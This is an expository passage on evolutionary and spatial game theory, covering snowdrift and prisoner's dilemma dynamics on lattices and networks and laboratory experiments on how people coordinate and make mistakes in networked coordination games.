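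Best-responding players can settle at less than this on the four-neighbour grid, but never at more. A player wants to shovel if at most two neighbours do, so once no one wants to switch, every shoveller has at least two waiting neighbours and every waiter has at least three shovelling ones. Counting the links between shovellers and waiters from each side shows that the share of shovellers must lie between 3/7 and 2/3. *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* derives limits of this kind for any cost. The upper limit is reached here, for example, when the players on every third diagonal wait and everyone else shovels.

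In 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli studied the snowdrift game with players who copied their neighbours instead of best-responding, and found that the lattice often lowered cooperation. Each player compared his score with that of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had scored higher, copied him with a probability proportional to the difference. The result surprised researchers because the snowdrift game favours cooperation more than the prisoner's dilemma does, and Hauert had found in his survey *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002) that space often helps cooperation, including in a small but important range of the prisoner's dilemma.

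Part of the reason is that a rare cooperator loses his advantage on a lattice. In a well-mixed population almost all waiters meet only other waiters and earn nothing, so a rare shoveller does better than they do. On the grid, he compares himself with the neighbours whose road he has cleared. If the cost is 3.2 instead of 2, a third of a well-mixed population shovels. A lone shoveller on the four-neighbour grid earns 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, while each of his neighbours earns 4. Two adjacent shovellers earn 4.8 each and can persist, so at this cost shovellers need other shovellers beside them, as cooperators need other cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

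But the copying rule matters at least as much as the game. An earlier study by Timothy Killingback and Doebeli, in which players always copied the best scorer, had found that space promotes cooperation in the equivalent hawk–dove game. In their 2009 review *Evolutionary game theory*, Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez compared the two games under each rule. They concluded that clusters behave in much the same way in both games and that the conflicting results came from the different rules. Under either rule, lattices raise cooperation in the snowdrift game when the temptation to defect is low and reduce it when the temptation is high. Their conclusion about the rules contradicts an earlier claim that the effect of a lattice hardly depends on how players update. Any general statement about space and cooperation therefore has to name the rule, so it matters how real people on a grid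 revise their choices.

The timing of revisions also matters in the snowdrift game, but its effect is the opposite of what Huberman and Glance found. EvoLudo, Hauert's online collection of simulations, includes snowdrift players who choose a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed strategy. When they revise simultaneously on a lattice, they cooperate about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in a well-mixed population with the same payoffs. When they revise one at a time, they cooperate more on a lattice than in a well-mixed population.

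### A map of chaos across games

Recent work treats the prisoner's dilemma and related games as a single family that varies only in its payoffs. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* sets the payoff for joint cooperation at 1 and for joint defection at 0. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 1 + u, and the cooperator earns v. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if u is positive and v negative, a snowdrift game if both are positive, and a stag hunt, which is a coordination game, if both are negative. Players on a four-neighbour grid all copy the best scorer at the same time, and they do not play against themselves.

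To detect chaos, the study runs two copies of the same grid that differ at a few sites and measures the share of sites at which they disagree. It asks whether the disagreement grows in the first round and whether any is left in the long run. Together, the two answers give four kinds of behaviour:

- **Ordered:** disagreement shrinks at once and disappears.
- **Transient chaos:** it grows at first, but the grid later settles and it disappears.
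- **Sustained chaos:** it grows and never disappears.
- **Subcritical chaos:** tiny differences die out, but larger ones persist for good.

The boundaries between these regions are nearly straight lines, and most follow from the same kind of counting as above. For example, a defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3(1 + u), which is more than a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns once u exceeds 1/3. Cooperators inside a cluster are then vulnerable to defection. Similarly, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 3 + v, which is more than a defector with two earns as long as v is above 2u − 1. Below that line, the borders between the strategies lock into fixed stripes.

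The initial share of cooperators determines which boundaries govern the first round, because it affects which small patterns are common. The limits of lasting chaos are the same whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent begin by cooperating, because clusters keep forming and breaking up, and after a while the same local patterns occur everywhere. These limits are the lines u = 1/3, v = 2u − 1 and, for u above 0.6, v = u/3.

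In the prisoner's dilemma, these lines leave a small triangle where chaos can last. It is widest at v = 0, the payoffs of Nowak and May, where u lies between 1/3 and 1/2. This corresponds to b between 4/3 and 3/2, the window Nowak gives for four neighbours. The window narrows as cooperators lose more to defectors, and closes at v = −1/3. Lasting chaos is therefore rare in the prisoner's dilemma and much more common in the snowdrift game. It does not occur in coordination games because u is negative there, and any initial turbulence dies down.

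The map applies only when all players revise their strategies at the same time. The study leaves one-at-a-time and probabilistic revision for later work, and Huberman and Glance's result suggests that the chaotic region would change most under these other rules.

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, let the payoffs depend on how many players cooperate. They start from a payoff table that holds when everybody cooperates. As cooperation declines, the rows for cooperating and defecting gradually swap, so that cooperating earns more than defecting when most players defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population then settles at half cooperators, whatever share it starts with. This follows directly from the assumption, because the two strategies earn the same payoffs at one half. Their lattice simulations agree with the well-mixed theory, so cooperators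 in this model do not need clusters to survive.

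## Experiments with people

Whether A or B wins in the models above depends on how players revise their choices, which researchers can measure directly. In a typical experiment, students sit at separate computers, each with a few fixed but anonymous neighbours, and everyone chooses at the same time for tens of rounds. Most people start with B, and they keep choosing it far more often than they would under the best-response rule.

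### Groups of three and circles of eight

In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus compared groups of three, in which everyone plays everyone, with circles on which each player has one neighbour on either side. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (2000), Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser describe that experiment again and add four more conditions. All six use this game:

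| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 80 | 60 |
| **Play B** | 10 | 90 |

The critical share is 30/(30 + 70) = 0.3, so a player with two neighbours prefers A if at least one of them plays A. A player with four neighbours prefers A if at least two of them play A, as in the running example.

Each condition had eight separate populations, and each population played 20 rounds. After each round, players learned how many of their neighbours had chosen each strategy, but not what the neighbours had earned. They did not know whether they were on a circle or a grid, or how large it was. In two conditions players received the lowest payoff from any of their encounters, and in the other four they received the average.

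| Condition | Players | A in round 1 | A over all rounds | Populations that ever reached all-A | Populations that ever reached all-B | Average rounds at all-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of three, lowest payoff | 3 | 29% | 15% | 2 | 7 | 15.5 |
| Circle, two neighbours, lowest payoff | 8 | 47% | 75% | 8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Group of three, average payoff | 3 | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 | 16.1 |
| Circle, two neighbours, average payoff | 8 | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 | 8.9 |
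| Circle, four neighbours, average payoff | 16 | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 4 × 4 torus, four neighbours, average payoff | 16 | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |

Groups of three almost always settled on B within a few rounds. Circles went to A only when players earned the lowest payoff from their neighbours rather than the average. A B-player with one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour raises his payoff from 10 to 60 by switching to A under the lowest-payoff rule, but only from 50 to 70 under averaging. Berninghaus and colleagues write in their introduction that all eight lowest-payoff circles ended at all-A, but in their results they count only four, although all eight reached it at some point.

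The groups were also smaller than the circles, with three members instead of eight, so some of the difference in results may come from the number of players and not from who meets whom. Earlier experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had found that small groups coordinate on the best equilibrium and large ones on the least risky.

### Did A spread from clusters?

Under the best-response rule, a circle in which each player has one neighbour on each side can end with everyone playing B only if nobody starts with A. When 31 per cent of players start with A, about one in twenty eight-player circles has no A players at the start. In the experiment with averaged payoffs, five of the eight circles reached all-B, and four of those stayed there.

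The border between A and B explains why. Berninghaus and colleagues report how often players chose A, given their own last choice and their neighbours' last choices. From these figures one can work out how a run of A-players should grow or shrink:

| Chance per round | Best response | Average payoff | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last A-player in a run changes to B | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| The first B-player beyond it changes to A | 100% | 20% | 35% |

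With averaged payoffs, gains and losses almost cancelled, and the border barely moved. When the lowest payoff counted, the run gained about one player at each end every five rounds, which is fast enough to matter on a circle of eight. This calculation treats all players alike, but some people probably favoured one strategy throughout, so a particular border could behave quite differently from the average one.

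A spread only where a mismatch hurt B-players badly, and even there it spread slowly. People tended to repeat their last choice whatever their neighbours did. On the two-neighbour circle with averaged payoffs, B-players whose neighbours had both just played A switched only 46 per cent of the time.

### Circles against grids

Apart from the third and fourth rows from the bottom of the first table, the cleanest comparison is between the circle and the torus with four neighbours, because the players had the same instructions.

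 The circle produced 34 per cent A and the torus 61 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

Best response would suggest the opposite, since under it A spreads from a small cluster on the circle but stalls on the grid. No population settled in any of the grid's steady states that contain both strategies.

Berninghaus and colleagues trace the difference to how often players changed strategy. Players did so in 14.1 per cent of decisions on the torus and 10.9 per cent on the circle, and those who had seen their neighbours change more often were more likely to pick A, the safer choice. To check that the network alone could cause the extra changes, they simulated a million 20-round games on each network with one simple response rule. Simulated players changed strategy 50 per cent of the time on the torus and 27 per cent on the circle. This is probably because the torus divides like a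 chequerboard, with each player responding only to players of the other colour, so patterns can flip back and forth when all players revise at once.

The simulated rule was symmetric between A and B, so it could not reproduce the gap in A-play itself. The evidence for that part of the explanation is a correlation across eight populations per network. Neighbourhood size made no significant difference on the circle, where 28 per cent of choices were A with two neighbours and 34 per cent with four.

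### Random, small-world and cliquish networks

A small-world network is mostly local but has a few long-range links. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found that people tended towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium on local, random and small-world networks, and chose B significantly more often on small-world networks than on the other two. Each network had 18 players with about four neighbours each, and each run lasted about 80 rounds. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, consider the differences small and doubt their statistical significance, since Cassar observed only ten runs.

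Their own experiment used an equivalent game. Two players who both choose B get 5 each, two who both choose A get 3 each, and in a mismatch the A-player gets 4 and the B-player 1, so the critical share is 1/3. Eighty people took part in four sessions of 20, playing 30 rounds on each of four networks. Everyone had five neighbours, in either a random network or one made up of four cliques with few links between them. Players saw their own payoff and how many neighbours had chosen each strategy.

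About 85 per cent of participants started with B, and play quickly approached full coordination on it. In the last round, three quarters of the cliques played B unanimously. Two of the eight cliquish populations ended with some cliques on A and others on B, which is possible under best response. The two kinds of network did not differ in their overall share of B.

Best-response simulations that started at 85 per cent B had predicted that B would be about 31 percentage points less common on the random network than on the cliquish one. With a 10 per cent mistake rate, simulations that started from 50 or 80 per cent B always ended at all-A. When Antonioni and colleagues replaced best response with the rule they had estimated from their subjects, the simulated gap disappeared, as in the laboratory.

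They also summarise two other experiments. In the first, which used three different payoff tables, groups on circles of eight reached all-A more often than well-mixed populations did, but still frequently ended at all-B. Best response described the well-mixed players on average, while a form of imitation fitted the circle players better. In the second, on networks of six, most groups coordinated on B whatever the network's shape, and experienced players did so very quickly.

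Models may predict behaviour better in games where the players disagree about which convention is best. In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2019), 240 people played such a game, and computer models predicted their behaviour better on less random networks.

### Starting a contagion on purpose

If nearly everybody starts with B, an experiment may never produce the cluster of A-players from which A is supposed to spread. Corbae and Duffy avoided this problem in *Contagion: An Experimental Study* (2000) by changing the payoffs partway through. At first one strategy was both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, but after the change one strategy was risk-dominant and the other payoff-dominant. They also compared local neighbourhoods with a population in which anyone could meet anyone.

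In *Experiments with Network Formation* (2007), Corbae and Duffy forced one randomly chosen member of each group of four to play A. The payoff from A was 35 whatever the other did, and B paid 60 against B and 0 against A, so the critical share was 25/60, or about 0.42. What the other three should do depends on the network:

- In a fully linked group, each has one A-neighbour out of three. B earns 40 on average and A earns 35, so they keep B.
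- On a circle of four, the two players next to the forced one have one A-neighbour out of two. B earns 30, so they switch to A, and the fourth player follows.
- In two separate pairs, the forced player's partner switches to A, and the other pair keeps B.

Players' choices matched the best equilibrium for their network more than 75 per cent of the time, and players earned about 90 per cent of what that equilibrium would have paid. When they could then choose their own links, groups that had begun in pairs formed pairs again 77 per cent of the time. Groups that had begun fully linked or on a circle recreated that network less than 3 per cent of the time. Once players had chosen to form pairs, they kept them for the rest of the session. So people who know that somebody nearby must play A limit their contacts, which players in models with fixed neighbours cannot do. When nobody was forced to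 play A, groups nearly always coordinated on B, whatever the network.

### Which mistakes people make

The circle and torus experiments allow a direct test of the two standard assumptions about mistakes. With four neighbours and averaged payoffs, the loss from choosing wrongly varies from 5 to 70:

| A-neighbours | Best response | Loss from the other choice | Wrong choices, circle | Wrong choices, torus |
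|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 30 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | B | 5 | 9% | 21% |
| 2 | A | 20 | 47% | 42% |
| 3 | A | 45 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | A | 70 | 3% | 2% |

Uniform mistakes would give the same percentage in every row. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, so the second row should have the highest rate. With the noise level fitted to the first row for the circle, the rule predicts 35 per cent wrong choices with one A-neighbour and 7 per cent with two, but the observed rates are 9 and 47 per cent.

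People behaved roughly as if they were following the majority, with a critical share of 1/2 instead of 0.3, which removes the advantage that makes A risk-dominant. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that players chose B in evenly split neighbourhoods because they hoped to get the others to switch, which is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain. Consistent with this, players on the circle with two A-neighbours out of four chose A 48 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 60 per cent in the last ten. On the torus the share rose from 55 to 64 per cent.

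Lim and Neary (2016) ran a larger test of mistakes in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. They had 240 students in twelve sessions of 20, and everyone in a session interacted with everyone else for 200 rounds. The players were in two groups that preferred different conventions. After each round they saw their own payoff and how many players had chosen each strategy. From the eleventh round on, they had ten seconds to choose.

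More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses to the previous round. The other 7.6 per cent followed a pattern that neither standard assumption describes:

- A player who had just departed from best response did so again about half the time. After a best response, the rate was only 3 to 4 per cent.
- People departed mainly towards the convention they preferred. In one game, when a convention was the best response for everybody, the group that liked it departed 2 per cent of the time and the other group 21 per cent.
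- Departures became rarer as the session went on.
- The payoff from the wrong choice did not make it more likely, as it would under the logit rule. None of the twelve sessions showed the full logit pattern.

When Lim and Neary pool the three games, they also find that people departed from the best response less often when it paid more. This resembles the idea Bergin and Lipman raised that satisfied people experiment less, but the effect is clear in only one of the games.

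The preference for one's own convention could matter more. Suppose that players in the running example, who all prefer all-B, departed from A 21 per cent of the time and from B 2 per cent. In a well-mixed population of 101, the 60 mistakes needed to leave all-A would be far more likely than the 40 needed to leave all-B, so B would last longer. This extrapolates from two groups with opposed interests to one with a common interest, so it is an illustration of the effect's size, not a prediction. The same bias would matter less on a circle with one neighbour on each side, where one mistake is enough to start A spreading.

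Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, reach a different conclusion about how lost payoff affects mistakes. They ran a similar game on networks and found that 96 per cent of decisions were best responses, and that players made fewer mistakes when a mistake lost them more payoff. They found little sign that mistakes cluster in time, though individuals differed in how often they made them. The two experiments agree on preferences. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) notes that Mäs and Nax also found fewer departures when the best response was the strategy the player preferred.

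Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement about whether larger losses make mistakes rarer. Mäs and Nax showed players what each choice would pay depending on how many others chose each option, so players could see how much a mistake would lose them. Lim and Neary showed the payoffs of each two-person encounter and gave players little time to work out the totals. Lim and Neary also point out that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six payoff levels, against 80 in their own, which makes it harder to detect a relation between the size of a loss and the frequency of mistakes. But Berninghaus and colleagues also gave players full payoff tables, and in their experiment mistakes that lost 20 were several times as common as mistakes that lost 5. Whether mistakes with larger losses are rarer therefore seems to depend on the setting.

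### Cooperation on fixed networks

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma test the copying rule on which spatial models of cooperation depend. In 2010 Arne Traulsen and colleagues put groups of 16 people on a 4 × 4 torus for 25 rounds. Players with fixed neighbours did not cooperate significantly more than players whose neighbours changed at random. Players also changed strategy without copying others more often than most models assume, and this breaks up the clusters that cooperators need.

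In the same year, Jelena Grujić and colleagues used a larger grid, 13 × 13, in which each player had eight neighbours. Cooperation fell to a low level but did not vanish. They found many defectors, fewer steady cooperators, and a large group who cooperated when enough of their neighbours had. A later experiment with more than a thousand players compared a grid with a scale-free network, in which a few people have very many neighbours. Antonioni and colleagues cite its finding that cooperation reached the same level on both. They also cite Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts, who found that the network had no significant effect on contributions to a common fund.

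People in these experiments responded mainly to what their neighbours had done, and much less to what those neighbours had earned. In Nowak and May's model, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster keeps cooperating because he sees a successful cooperator behind him. Someone who cooperates only when enough neighbours do has no such reason, and a few defectors next to him can make him stop.

In 2014 David Rand and colleagues found that fixed networks help cooperation. A cooperator paid a cost c for each neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit b, and the experimenters varied b and the number of neighbours k. Cooperation stayed high when b/c was greater than k, but declined when it was not or when the experimenters reshuffled the neighbours.

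This condition explains much of the earlier failure. On a grid with eight neighbours, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost, which is far from the payoffs experimenters usually choose. The condition also agrees with Foxall and Lanchier's condition for a line, where each player has two neighbours, which becomes b > 2c for these payoffs.

### Short sessions and long-run predictions

A session of 20 to 200 rounds is too short to show where a population spends most of its time in the limit of vanishingly rare mistakes. A well-mixed population can take far longer than that just to reach A. Mistakes in the laboratory are also too frequent for the limit to apply. In Lim and Neary's experiment, about 1.5 of the 20 players departed from best response in an average round, whereas the zero-noise predictions require this number to be well below one.

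On a small circle, however, 20 rounds are a fair test, because under best response A would spread to all eight players within a few rounds. When circles of eight settled on all-B, the cause was therefore how people responded to their neighbours, not a lack of time. The four-neighbour conditions are less conclusive, because those populations followed a uniform convention in only about a quarter of the rounds and were still changing when play stopped.

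Conventions change within a session if it is long enough and the group is small enough. Lim and Neary's populations moved from one basin of attraction to another between 5 and 27 times in 200 rounds. Stochastic stability describes this kind of movement, although 200 rounds are too few to measure the long-run share of time spent in each basin.

Longer sessions would not settle the matter, because people take the length into account. In an earlier experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart, groups that played more rounds were more likely to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Players who expect many more rounds can accept lower payoffs from B for a while in the hope that the others will follow. In the models, a longer horizon instead helps A, because it gives rare mistakes time to occur.
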